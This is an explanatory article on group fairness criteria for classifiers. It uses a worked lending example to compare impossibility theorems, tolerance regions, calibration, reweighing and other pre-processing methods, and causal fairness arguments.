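Passing a list of tests does not establish the condition. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of criteria that a model satisfies, there is another that it violates. They represent the difference between the groups' distributions as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when its direction is perpendicular to the difference. If every criterion on the list holds, the criterion in the direction of the difference itself is not on the list, and it fails. A longer, well-chosen list reduces the largest difference that could remain, but never to zero. These results hold even when base rates are equal. The lender can therefore infer little about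 next year's classifier from four matching rates for this year's.

### Allowing small gaps

When base rates differ between groups in the recorded data, one response is to allow small gaps between groups on the criteria. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and colleagues use the term "fairness region" for the set of classifiers that keep every gap within a chosen tolerance.

They begin with FPR, FNR and overall accuracy, for which the region has a simple formula. If γ is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates, the region covers this share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR:

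4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For the lender, d is 20 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points the formula gives 75%. The figure is high because accuracy is easy to equalize. A group's FPR and FNR must be within 2γ/d of each other, here 50 points, and even a classifier that gets 90% of both kinds of borrower wrong meets that requirement. The lender's original classifier is also well inside the region, despite its 18-point gap in PPV.

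With PPV in place of accuracy, they found no formula, so they rounded all rates to whole percentages and used a solver to count the solutions. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% allowed more solutions than 10% and 20%, although both pairs differ by 10 points.

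What such a solution looks like for the lender is easier to see in an example. Suppose it acquired a much better model with these results:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Repayers flagged | 50 of 500 | 35 of 700 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 10% | 5% |
| PPV | 89% | 87% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |

The gaps in FNR, FPR and PPV are all within 5 points, but a blue borrower who will repay is twice as likely as a green one to be flagged. The selection rates are 17.5 points apart, and the tolerance doesn't limit this gap because Bell and colleagues leave out demographic parity.

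They acknowledge the problem with small rates, giving the example of FPRs of 0.2% and 4%, which a tolerance of 5 points would accept. For their experiments on real data, they therefore switched to ratios and required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. The lender's improved model would fail that test.

The experiments used five datasets:

- results of Ukraine's 2021 school-leaving exams (389,322 records)
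- grades of Portuguese secondary school students (1,044)
- repayment records of bank customers in Taiwan (30,000)
- symptoms of patients at a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh (520)
- US census survey data on income, jobs, health coverage, moving house and commuting (millions)

These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each one, a program searched lists of people of different lengths for one that met the three ratio limits and was as precise as a list made without them. The program capped precision at 70%, so at least 30% of each list had to be mistakes.

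Only 3 of the 32 combinations had no workable list length, and in 15 every length worked. Large differences in base rates mostly limited which lengths worked. Among the diabetes patients, 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, and only lists covering 5% to 10% of patients worked. The three failures had smaller gaps but also lower base rates. In the German exam, for example, the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students.

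Bell and colleagues conclude that fairness on several measures is much more attainable than people had believed, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The program chose its lists using the true outcomes, so it showed that a list can be fair on those measures given the numbers of people with each outcome. A lender has to choose applicants by their features, which may not be informative enough to produce such a list. Bell and colleagues say that how to find a suitable model remains open.

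Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, build on this work, though they say it used 18 datasets when it used five. They urge researchers to define tolerances for conflicting measures, and argue that each measure expresses what some people mean by fairness, so dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. This is a reason to keep measuring everything, but the lender can't use it to decide whether a gap of 5 points is acceptable. For someone wrongly refused a loan, the answer may depend on which group has the higher rate.

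### Calibrated scores with equal-error flags

Reich and Vijaykumar avoid the conflict, without allowing any tolerance, by applying the criteria to different outputs. They require the score to be calibrated within groups and the flags produced by a single cut-off to have equal error rates. Because the score is calibrated, a user who knows each borrower's group has no reason to set different cut-offs. The lender's original score, cut at 50%, already meets both requirements.

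Reich and Vijaykumar show that a set of flags can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c if and only if, in each group, at least a share c of the flagged people have outcome 1 and less than a share c of the unflagged people do. The condition is necessary because if every flagged person has a calibrated risk of at least c, then so does the flagged group as a whole, and the same reasoning applies to unflagged people below c. It is also sufficient, because we can score each person by the share with outcome 1 among people in the same group with the same flag. For the lender, flagged blue and green borrowers would score 78% and 60%, and unflagged ones 27% and 14%. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 50% reproduces the flags.

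Equal error rates add the requirement that both groups meet the condition with the same FPR and FNR. Since the group with the lower base rate has the lower PPV, it sets the limit for flagged people:

(1 − FNR)/FPR ≥ [c/(1 − c)] / (base-rate odds of that group)

The lender's flags have a ratio of 70/20, or 3.5. With a cut-off of 50%, the right side is 1 divided by 3/7, or 2.3, so the condition holds. If the lender refused only borrowers with a risk of 65% or more, the right side would be 4.3 and these error rates would not meet the condition. The other limit comes from unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate. More informative features make both limits easier to meet, while deleting features makes them harder to meet.

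When the conditions can be met, their method picks the feasible error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss. It then finds the most accurate calibrated score that produces those rates, which involves moving some people to a different score at random. They applied it to the Broward County COMPAS scores with a cut-off of 54%, and it removed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

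They also simulated a lender with data from a US household survey. The model predicted from more than 1,800 features whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later, and the lender approved anyone with a score above about 90%. This time they equalized only the chance that a creditworthy person gets a loan:

| Model | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
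|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, calibrated with equal approval of the creditworthy | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features removed | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalizing the approval rates made the lender slightly worse off and led it to deny loans to some creditworthy people in the more educated group. Removing sensitive features, the common alternative, was worse for both groups and for the lender, and it left a gap of 8.5 points. Calibration did not add to the lender's loss from equalizing the approval rates.

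Chouldechova's identity still applies to the flags, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that these have unequal predictive values. Someone who sees the scores can take this into account, but a borrower who receives only a refusal cannot. Demographic parity also fails.

### Changing how people behave

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax. Each person has a private cost of complying. An algorithm sees a noisy signal of what the person did and makes a favorable or an unfavorable decision. The stakes, r, are how much more the favorable decision is worth to the person than the unfavorable one.

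Let T be the share of compliers who get the favorable decision and F the share of non-compliers who get it. Complying raises a person's chance of a favorable decision by T − F, so with stakes of r, complying is worth r × (T − F). People comply if their cost is no higher than that. If T is 80%, F is 30% and r is 2 units, everyone with a cost of up to 1 unit complies. The group's base rate is the share of its members whose cost is at most r × (T − F).

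The construction has two stages.

1. *Equalize the error rates.* The designer picks a cut-off on the signal for each group and grants the favorable decision with one probability below it and a higher probability above it. Adjusting these probabilities by group gives both groups the same T and F. If the signal is more reliable for one group, this means adding randomness to that group's decisions.
2. *Adjust the stakes.* The designer raises r for the group with higher costs until the same share of each group complies. This leaves T and F alone, because each is calculated among people who behaved the same way.

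Base rates and error rates are now equal, so the two tables are identical and all four criteria hold. Penn and Patty prove that a designer who can set different stakes for the two groups can always make all four hold. The design in their proof isn't practical, since it gives half of all non-compliers the favorable decision, and they present it only to show what is possible.

The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Suppose that the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. With T − F at 0.5, getting 84% of each group to comply takes stakes of 2 units for group X and 4 units for group Y. If the stakes are a fine, members of group Y pay twice as much for the same finding.

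Sometimes equal stakes are enough. This requires a cost level below which the two groups have the same share of members, and Penn and Patty give one example where that level is positive and one where it is negative:

| Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y | Would comply anyway (X / Y) | Comply under equal stakes that match the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50% / 16% | 84% in both |
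| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50% / 84% | 16% in both |

In the upper row, strong incentives bring both groups up to the same level. In the lower row, equal stakes can match the groups only by rewarding people for breaking the rule, which satisfies all four criteria but defeats the purpose of the rule. Different stakes for the two groups would avoid this. If group Y's costs are higher throughout, as in the example with the fines, no equal stakes will work.

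Penn and Patty point out that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as with income-based fines and means-tested benefits. Those consequences depend on a person's finances, though, and ones that depend on race or gender would be harder to defend. US antidiscrimination law distinguishes between treating groups differently and applying a neutral rule that affects them differently. Penn and Patty show when a designer must choose between the two, but take no position on which is right.

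Somerstep and colleagues earlier studied a similar idea in a labor market. An employer announces a hiring policy, workers decide how much to invest in their skills, and the criteria apply to the resulting workforce. With a single skill and one hiring threshold for each group, the employer cannot satisfy all the criteria. If one group starts with lower skills or faces higher training costs, the employer needs different thresholds to make the groups equally productive, but equal error rates require the same threshold.

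All the criteria can hold at once if workers have several skills and can improve some of them but not others. The employer weights the skills differently for each group. The weights on improvable skills determine how much workers train, so the employer can set them to close the productivity gap. It can then adjust the error rates through the weights on fixed skills, which don't affect anyone's behavior. Somerstep and colleagues prove this for normally distributed skills and quadratic training costs, when the groups differ in either initial skills or training costs but not both. They also assume that the employer has a correct model of how workers respond.

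Both models reach equal outcomes by treating the groups differently. In the labor market, two workers with the same skills can have different chances of being hired because of their groups. Penn and Patty argue that their version makes this difference in treatment explicit. They also take the groups' costs and signals as fixed, while Somerstep and colleagues rely on the population changing over time until the differences disappear.

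Neither approach helps with outcomes that already exist. Penn and Patty limit their model to ongoing choices such as paying taxes or following regulations, and exclude criminal histories and medical diagnoses. The lender could use new terms to influence future borrowers, but it could not change the outcomes it has already recorded.

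## What can pre-processing achieve without a causal model?

A lender can adjust the data on its past loans before using it to train a new model. The older pre-processing methods need only simple statistics, such as each group's base rate, and no explanation of why the base rates differ.

The simplest pre-processing method is to delete the protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders (2012) tested this in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, using a decision tree to predict which people in US census records earn more than $50,000 a year. The share of men predicted to have a high income was 16.5 percentage points larger than the share of women. After they removed the column for sex, the gap was 16.7 points, because other columns are correlated with sex. On Dutch census data, removing the column cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

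### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders favored methods that use the protected attribute to repair the training data. Their reweighing method gives each person a weight, and a model trained with weights treats a mistake on someone with a weight of 2 like mistakes on two people with a weight of 1. The weights make group and outcome independent in the weighted data:

weight = (share of people who would have this group and outcome under independence) / (share who actually do)

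In the lender's data, half the borrowers are blue, and 40% of all borrowers (800 of 2,000) failed to repay. If group and outcome were independent, blue borrowers who failed to repay would make up 50% × 40% = 20% of all borrowers. They actually make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

| | Actual share | Share under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, failed to repay | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
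| Blue, repaid | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Green, failed to repay | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| Green, repaid | 35% | 30% | 0.86 |

The 500 blue failures now count as 400, and so do the 300 green failures. Each group still has a total weight of 1,000, so both weighted base rates are 40%.

Suppose the lender keeps its original classifier and counts each borrower by weight. In the blue group, the 350 correct flags count as 280 and the 100 false flags as 120. In the green group, the 210 correct flags count as 280 and the 140 false flags as 120. Both groups now have the same table:

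| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to repay | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Repaid | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

On the altered data, all four criteria hold, with a selection rate of 40%, an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 30% and a PPV of 70% in both groups. But the lender has not changed any flags, so among the actual borrowers the PPVs are still 78% and 60%, and the selection rates are still 45% and 35%.

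Passing all four tests on the weighted data shows only that a classifier has equal error rates on the recorded data. Everyone with the same group and outcome has the same weight, so the weights cancel out of the FPR and the FNR, and weighting changes neither rate. Since the weighted base rates are equal, equal error rates are then enough to meet all four criteria on the weighted data.

### Training a new model with the weights

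Normally the lender would use the weights to train a new model. In the blue group, each failure has a weight of 0.8 and each repayment 1.2, so a model that uses group as an input learns odds of failure two-thirds (0.8/1.2) of those in the recorded data. For green borrowers, it learns odds 1.56 times the recorded odds. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The weights move each group's predictions toward the overall base rate.

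We can apply this to the lender's score table, assuming that the new model has the same information as the old one. The 40 blue borrowers who scored 55% now score 45%, below the 50% cut-off, so they lose their flags. Those who scored 80% now score 73% and keep theirs. Green borrowers who scored 35% rise to 46%, still below the cut-off, so no green flags change.

| | Selection rate (blue / green) | FPR | FNR | PPV |
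|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, recorded data | 45% / 35% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 30% | 78% / 60% |
| Original classifier, weighted data | 40% / 40% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% |
| New classifier, recorded data | 41% / 35% | 16% / 20% | 34% / 30% | 80% / 60% |

The gap in selection rates shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the error rates, which were equal, now differ by about 4 points, and the gap in PPV widens from 18 points to 20. Even on the weighted data, the new classifier does not satisfy all the criteria, since it flags 36% of blue borrowers and 40% of green ones.

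The weights change a small group's odds of failure more than a large group's, because the overall base rate is closer to the large group's. If blue borrowers were only a fifth of the total, the overall base rate would be 34%. The weights would cut a blue borrower's odds of failure almost in half and raise a green borrower's by only a fifth.

### Changing or resampling the data

Kamiran and Calders also proposed "massaging", which changes labels until the base rates match. For each group's worth of labels changed in one direction, it changes the same number in the other, so the overall base rate stays the same. The number to change in each group is

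(gap in base rates) × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / (total size)

For the lender, this is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100. The method therefore relabels 100 blue borrowers who failed as repayers and 100 green borrowers who repaid as failures. It ranks people with a score trained on the same data and starts with those whose scores best fit the new label. With the lender's score, these are the blue failures with the lowest risk scores (17 at 10% and 83 at 35%) and the green repayers with the highest (14 at 80% and 86 at 55%).

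Both base rates are now 40%, as with reweighing, but the original classifier looks very different on the new labels:

| | Selection rate | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 45% | 17% | 13% | 78% |
| Green | 35% | 7% | 23% | 89% |

None of the four criteria holds. So even among methods that equalize the base rates, which criteria a classifier meets depends on whose outcomes the method changes. Accuracy on the new labels also rose from 76% to 86%, although the flags are the same, because massaging changed labels that disagreed with the score. A lender that judged its classifier on massaged labels would think it much more accurate than it is. Kamiran and Calders avoided this by pre-processing only the training data and testing on unaltered records.

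Resampling can be used when a training procedure cannot use weights. It duplicates people in the two combinations of group and outcome that reweighing would count more and drops people from the other two. Uniform sampling picks these people at random, while preferential sampling picks those nearest the decision boundary. On the US census data, preferential sampling reduced the gap in a decision tree's selection rates from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

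Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when recorded base rates differ. Kamiran and Calders proved that reducing a perfect classifier's selection gap lowers its accuracy by at least the size of the reduction times the smaller group's share of the population. The lender's perfect classifier would have a selection gap of 20 points, so closing it would lower accuracy by at least 10 points.

They measured accuracy and the gap in selection rates. They did not report error rates by group or PPVs, so their results do not show what happened to the other criteria.

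### Features that hide the group

Fair representation learning replaces a person's features with new ones from which the person's group is hard to predict. The lender could then give these features to any analyst, and every model trained on them would inherit some of their fairness.

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called learned fair representations (LFR). It describes each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are typical profiles learned from the data. According to Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, the training aims for the two groups to resemble the prototypes in equal proportions, and for the prototypes to keep as much other information about people as possible and allow accurate predictions.

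Some later methods with similar aims use adversarial training, in which one model learns to predict the group from the new features and another learns to produce features that make those predictions fail. Others use variational methods, which compress the features into a random code and add a penalty when the two groups' codes have different distributions.

Equalizing base rates can conflict with keeping the data useful. Oldfield and colleagues found that LFR sometimes reached similar base rates by giving nearly everyone the same label. On COMPAS data, it reduced positive labels from 2,795 to 161. On a German credit dataset, it labeled all 1,000 applicants positive, which makes the base rates identical but the data useless.

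If the new features have the same distribution in both groups, any model that uses only them will have equal selection rates. Every such model will also have equal error rates only if the features have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that features with both properties carry no information about the outcome when base rates differ.

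The conflict between demographic parity and error rate balance applies to features as well as flags. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of borrowers who fail to repay have high debt, compared with 20% of those who repay. Because a larger share of the blue group fails to repay, 40% of blue borrowers have high debt and 32% of green borrowers do. As with flags, these overall shares could match only if high debt were equally common among those who repay and those who do not. The same holds for every combination of features, so a better training procedure cannot remove the conflict.

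### How much signal is left

Features or flags that allow some unfairness can keep some signal. For yes-or-no predictions, Matsui Smola and Smola measure the signal as TPR − FPR, where the true positive rate, TPR, is 1 − FNR. They prove that in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / (gap in base rates)

The numerator is the total unfairness. The lender's original classifier has a selection gap of 0.10 and no gap in error rates, so its signal can be at most 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Its actual signal is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.5, which equals the bound, so no classifier could have more signal without more total unfairness.

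The classifier the lender trained with weights does slightly worse. Its selection gap is 0.06 and the larger of its error-rate gaps is 0.044, for a total of 0.104. Its signal in the blue group falls to 0.49. Reweighing moved the unfairness from selection rates to error rates without reducing the total.

A lender can reduce unfairness, keep error rates equal and stay on the bound by ignoring its classifier for some borrowers. If it leaves a randomly chosen half of all borrowers unflagged, the TPR falls to 35% and the FPR to 10% in both groups. The selection gap falls to 5 points, and the signal halves to 0.25. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this kind of mixing reaches every point on the bound, up to the largest signal possible with equal error rates.

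They tested feature-learning methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | Groups | Outcome | Gap in base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census records) | men, women | income above $50,000 | 19.9 points |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | re-arrest within two years | 13.2 points |
| California census survey, 2018 | white and non-white respondents | income above a threshold | 8.6 points |

On each, they trained an adversarial method, a variational method and LFR, with many settings for the weight on fairness. They then trained a classifier on the new features and measured its signal and unfairness on people outside the training data, using their recorded outcomes. Every result respected the bound, which is not evidence for the theorem because the bound holds for any classifier on any set of people. Most results were well below the bound, so these methods gave up more signal than their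 remaining unfairness required.

For comparison, Matsui Smola and Smola computed the best rules that use a separate, partly random cut-off for each group. They split each dataset ten times, and in all 30 cases the best rule with equal error rates had as much signal as the best unconstrained cut-off had for the group that was harder to predict. Only the easier group lost signal, which fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on Adult and from 0.37 to 0.31 on COMPAS.

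Equal error rates at those levels still imply unequal selection rates. Multiplying the signal by the gap in base rates gives a selection gap of about 13 points on Adult and 4 on COMPAS. On held-out data, total unfairness was 1.09 times the minimum for the signal on Adult and almost exactly the minimum on the California data. On COMPAS it was 1.87 times the minimum, but that dataset is too small to tell whether the rule really exceeds the minimum or the difference is due to chance.

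### Tests on outcomes that nobody has altered

The most recent tests of reweighing, from November 2026, keep the recorded outcomes of the test data. Ionescu and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 people in which some have a condition, such as a disease, that a model should detect. They ran each setting 3,000 times, computed the weights from the training data only, and tested on people the models had not seen. These are averages for logistic regression when a minority, 20% of the population, has the higher base rate:

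| | Minority (base rate 13.5%) | Majority (base rate 10%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, before → after | 12.6% → 11.1% | 8.5% → 9.0% | 4.1 → 2.1 points |
| FNR, before → after | 30.7% → 36.8% | 41.0% → 38.9% | 10.3 → 2.1 points |
| PPV, before → after | 74% → 77% | 69% → 68% | 5 → 9 points |

Ionescu and colleagues do not report PPVs, so we estimated the last row from their other averages. Demographic parity and FNR equality improve, but predictive parity gets worse. With the base rates fixed, we would expect something like this from Chouldechova's identity.

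About three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap in false negative rates (FNR) came from missing more cases in the minority, 82 more per 10,000 members. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its FNR rose by only 2 points. The same pattern appeared with six kinds of classifier, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points each time, so checking accuracy would not reveal the pattern.

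Reweighing can narrow or widen the gap in error rates, depending on the initial gap. An ordinary model often misses a smaller share of positive cases in the group with the higher base rate, and reweighing then brings the two FNRs closer together. If the FNRs are already close, reweighing pushes them apart, as happened to the lender. Ionescu and colleagues saw this with a decision tree, whose FNR gap was 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward.

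Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, found both patterns in real data. They compared methods on five datasets, holding back a quarter of each for testing, and reported ratios between groups, where 1 means equality. With logistic regression, three of the datasets gave these results:

| Dataset (groups compared) | Ratio of selection rates: none / reweighing / preferential sampling | Ratio of TPRs: none / reweighing / preferential sampling |
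|---|---|---|
| Adult (women / men) | 0.32 / 0.63 / 1.12 | 0.93 / 1.31 / 1.77 |
| Taiwanese credit (women / men) | 0.57 / 0.78 / 1.14 | 0.73 / 0.91 / 1.36 |
| US home-equity credit (shorter / longer credit history) | 1.78 / 1.23 / 1.19 | 1.33 / 1.00 / 0.98 |

On the home-equity data, the selection-rate and TPR ratios both started far from 1 in the same direction, and reweighing and preferential sampling each improved both. On Adult, the selection rates were very unequal but the TPRs were nearly equal. Reweighing roughly doubled the selection ratio and made high-earning women 1.31 times as likely as high-earning men to be correctly identified. Preferential sampling came closest to demographic parity on Adult but had the most unequal TPRs. The other two kinds of model, both based on decision trees, showed the same pattern on Adult. On the remaining two datasets, which cover German and US credit,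 logistic regression had ratios close to 1 from the start, and reweighing changed little.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a broader benchmark, gives a similar ranking. It trained models mainly on synthetic records, generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data, and tested them on real ones. Reweighing reduced gaps in selection rates more than gaps in TPR, and lowered accuracy moderately. The disparate impact remover, which shifts each feature until its distribution matches across groups, had little effect. LFR often brought both gaps close to zero, but accuracy fell sharply, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one outcome in the data, so no model could be trained. Some of this accuracy loss may not be a flaw in LFR, because the signal bound would leave the classifier with no signal if the FPR gap were zero as well.

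Results in medicine are mixed too. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tests three methods on data from patients being treated for opioid addiction. Reweighing narrowed the FPR gap between Black and white patients, but the methods' improvements often came with higher error rates for at least one group. The FPR gap between younger and older patients fell from 10.8 to 2.6 points with logistic regression and rose from 4.4 to 7.4 points with a neural network.

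All these tests treat the recorded outcomes as correct, but the records may be wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If doctors screen minority mothers less often, the records will show too few cases among them, and raising their predicted risk may correct an error. If the records are accurate and the minority's rate is higher, reweighing causes doctors to miss more of its cases. The weights depend only on the recorded counts, so they would be the same whether or not those counts were accurate.

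Kamiran and Calders faced the same problem when choosing how to measure accuracy. They conceded that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels, but they still measured it on the recorded labels because any alternative would require assumptions about whose labels were wrong. A causal model is one way to state such assumptions.

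## How does the causal argument make the conflict disappear?

A lender can equalize the base rates by reweighing its data, without explaining why they differ. The causal approach requires an explanation, and it rests on a theory of what a fair decision is. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) presented that theory in *What Is Fairness?*, and Leininger and colleagues later used it to argue that the four criteria need not conflict.

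### Who counts as equal

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are alike in every way, so each task needs a rule about which differences matter. For income tax, the relevant difference is income. For a loan, it is the borrower's true probability of failing to repay, so two borrowers with the same probability should get the same decision. On this account, accurate prediction is part of fairness, and a lender with inaccurate estimates treats people unfairly even if there are no protected groups.

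A protected attribute changes which risk the lender should use. Suppose employers pay blue workers less, and this makes a blue borrower more likely to default than a green borrower who differs only in group and its effects. Their actual risks differ, but a society may decide that blue borrowers should not bear the consequences of that pay gap, and then the two count as equals. The lender should use the risk each would have in the fictitious and normatively desired (FiND) world, where the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

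Removing only the direct effect would not be enough. If lower pay leads blue borrowers into debt, a lender that refuses people with high debt still disadvantages them for being blue. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl argue that many current laws allow no exception for such indirect effects, because they forbid treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, whatever path its effects take.

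*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how much predictions can differ between the two worlds. A bank's model gives Amina, a mortgage applicant, a 30% chance of repaying, while a model based on a world without gender discrimination gives her 97%.

### The loan graph before and after

In the loan graph of Leininger and colleagues, three of the eight arrows run from the group to credit amount, debt and failure to repay. The FiND world lacks these three arrows, so the group is no longer connected to the other variables. Each borrower keeps their group and age, but may have a different credit amount, debt and outcome. An asterisk marks the FiND versions of these variables, so Y* is the outcome in the FiND world and Y is the recorded one.

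Removing the arrow from group to debt means replacing the rule that generates debt with one that depends only on age. Leininger and colleagues choose one group as the reference and apply its rules to everyone. If green is the reference, a 30-year-old blue borrower's debt follows the same distribution as a 30-year-old green borrower's. The outcome also follows the green group's rule.

The choice of reference is arbitrary. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, point out that the reference could be either group or something in between, since each choice removes the group's effect. In their experiments, changing the reference mainly moved everyone's predictions up or down. If the lender's blue and green borrowers have the same ages, 30% of each group fails to repay with green as the reference, and 50% with blue.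 The criteria hold in both cases, but a borrower near a fixed cut-off could get the loan in one FiND world and not in the other.

### The derivation

In the FiND world, we can generate a borrower in four steps:

1. Draw the group.
2. Draw the age, ignoring the group.
3. Draw the credit amount and debt from distributions that depend only on age.
4. Draw the outcome from a probability that depends on age, credit amount and debt.

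Let C be age and X* be the credit amount and debt. Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives

P(A, C, X*, Y*) = P(A) × P(C) × P(X* | C) × P(Y* | C, X*)

The group appears only in the first factor, so every combination of age, features and outcome is equally common in both groups. This means that (C, X*, Y*) ⫫ A, which is the joint condition that covers every classifier.

Now let a model compute a prediction Ŷ* from C and X*. Since the whole record is independent of the group, so is anything that a model computes from part of it, together with the outcome:

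(Ŷ*, Y*) ⫫ A

The four criteria follow:

- *Demographic parity.* The pair is independent of the group, so Ŷ* alone is too, and the selection rates match.
- *Equal error rates.* P(Ŷ* | Y*, A) equals P(Ŷ*, Y* | A) divided by P(Y* | A). Neither of these depends on the group, so the FPRs match and so do the FNRs.
- *Predictive parity.* P(Y* | Ŷ*, A) equals P(Ŷ*, Y* | A) divided by P(Ŷ* | A). Again, neither depends on the group, so the PPVs match.

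The proof applies even to a model that flags people at random. Such a model meets all four criteria, which is why Bothmann, Peters and Bischl also require accurate predictions in the FiND world. But the model has to use the transformed features in both training and prediction. If the lender trains it on transformed data and then enters a new applicant's recorded debt, the prediction depends on the group again and the proof no longer applies.

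### Why two separate independences are not enough

Leininger and colleagues reach the same conclusion more briefly. They argue that Y* and Ŷ* are each independent of the group and then cite two rules for reasoning about independence.

*Weak union* is the rule that if the group is independent of a pair of variables, it is also independent of either one given the other. The rule holds for any data, and the derivation above uses it in the step that divides one probability by another.

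*Composition* is the property that if the group is independent of each of two variables, it is independent of the pair. Not all data have this property. In the earlier coin example, the prediction and the outcome were each independent of the group, yet anyone who knew both could work out the group.

Composition holds for independences read off a causal graph. If no path connects the group to Y* and none connects it to Ŷ*, then none connects it to the pair (Y*, Ŷ*). The graph of the coin example has an arrow from group to prediction, so it does not imply that group and prediction are independent, and they are independent only because the numbers happen to cancel out.

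Leininger and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct, but it depends on the graph. They also call predictive parity a direct consequence of Y* ⫫ A, but that condition alone does not imply it. The difference matters when a lender has to work with transformed data instead of a graph, because matching base rates and selection rates do not establish that all the criteria hold.

### An exception to the theorems

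The causal argument is consistent with the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. Both allow the criteria to hold together when base rates are equal, and the FiND world has equal base rates by construction. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also speak of "overcoming" the trade-off. Their argument is a reason for working with equal base rates, which they consider justified if the recorded difference in base rates comes entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

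The lender's recorded base rates are still 50% and 30%. Of the four criteria, only demographic parity is sure to carry over from the FiND world to the recorded outcomes, because it does not involve outcomes. When base rates differ, no informative classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates. So if the FiND predictions are informative about who actually failed to repay, their error rates on the recorded outcomes must differ between the groups.

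### Testing the assumptions

The derivation relies on three assumptions:

- Nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute.
- There are no hidden common causes, meaning that no variable outside the graph affects two or more of the variables in it. Researchers call this causal sufficiency.
- Every path from the protected attribute to the outcome is unfair.

The first two are factual claims that justify drawing age without looking at the group, and the proof fails without them. The third is a value judgment, and other versions of the FiND world keep some of the paths.

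Suppose that 60% of blue borrowers are young and 40% of green borrowers are, although being blue or green does not affect anyone's age. Suppose also that we have removed every effect of the group, so that a young borrower has a 20% risk of failing to repay and an older one has a 10% risk, whichever group they belong to. The base rates are then

blue: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

green: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

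If the lender flags everyone with a risk above 15%, it flags the young:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 16% | 14% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| FPR | 57% | 37% |
| FNR | 25% | 43% |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |

Predictive parity holds, while demographic parity and equal error rates fail by wide margins, even though the base rates differ by only 2 points. Yet this is a FiND world by definition, since changing a borrower's group would change neither their age nor their risk. Leininger and colleagues write that a protected attribute with no causal effect on the outcome is statistically independent of it. That is true under their first two assumptions but not in general.

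The lender could also adjust the data until both groups have the same ages, and all four criteria would then hold. But it could no longer justify the change as removing an effect of group membership, because group membership had no effect on age.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, prove that the difference in outcome rates between two groups equals the causal effect of group membership plus the difference between the groups' "spurious effects". A group's spurious effect is its observed rate minus the rate we would see if everyone belonged to that group. In the age example, with groups of equal size, 15% of people would fail to repay whether everyone were blue or everyone were green. The spurious effects are +1 point for blue and −1 point for green, which accounts for the whole gap of 2 points. Plecko and Bareinboim note that part of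 the link between race and a high-risk rating for recidivism may be spurious, because race is associated with other demographic characteristics.

#### Where such a link could come from

If group membership does not affect age, something else must link them, such as a common cause. For instance, a past wave of migration can shape both a town's ethnic makeup and its residents' ages.

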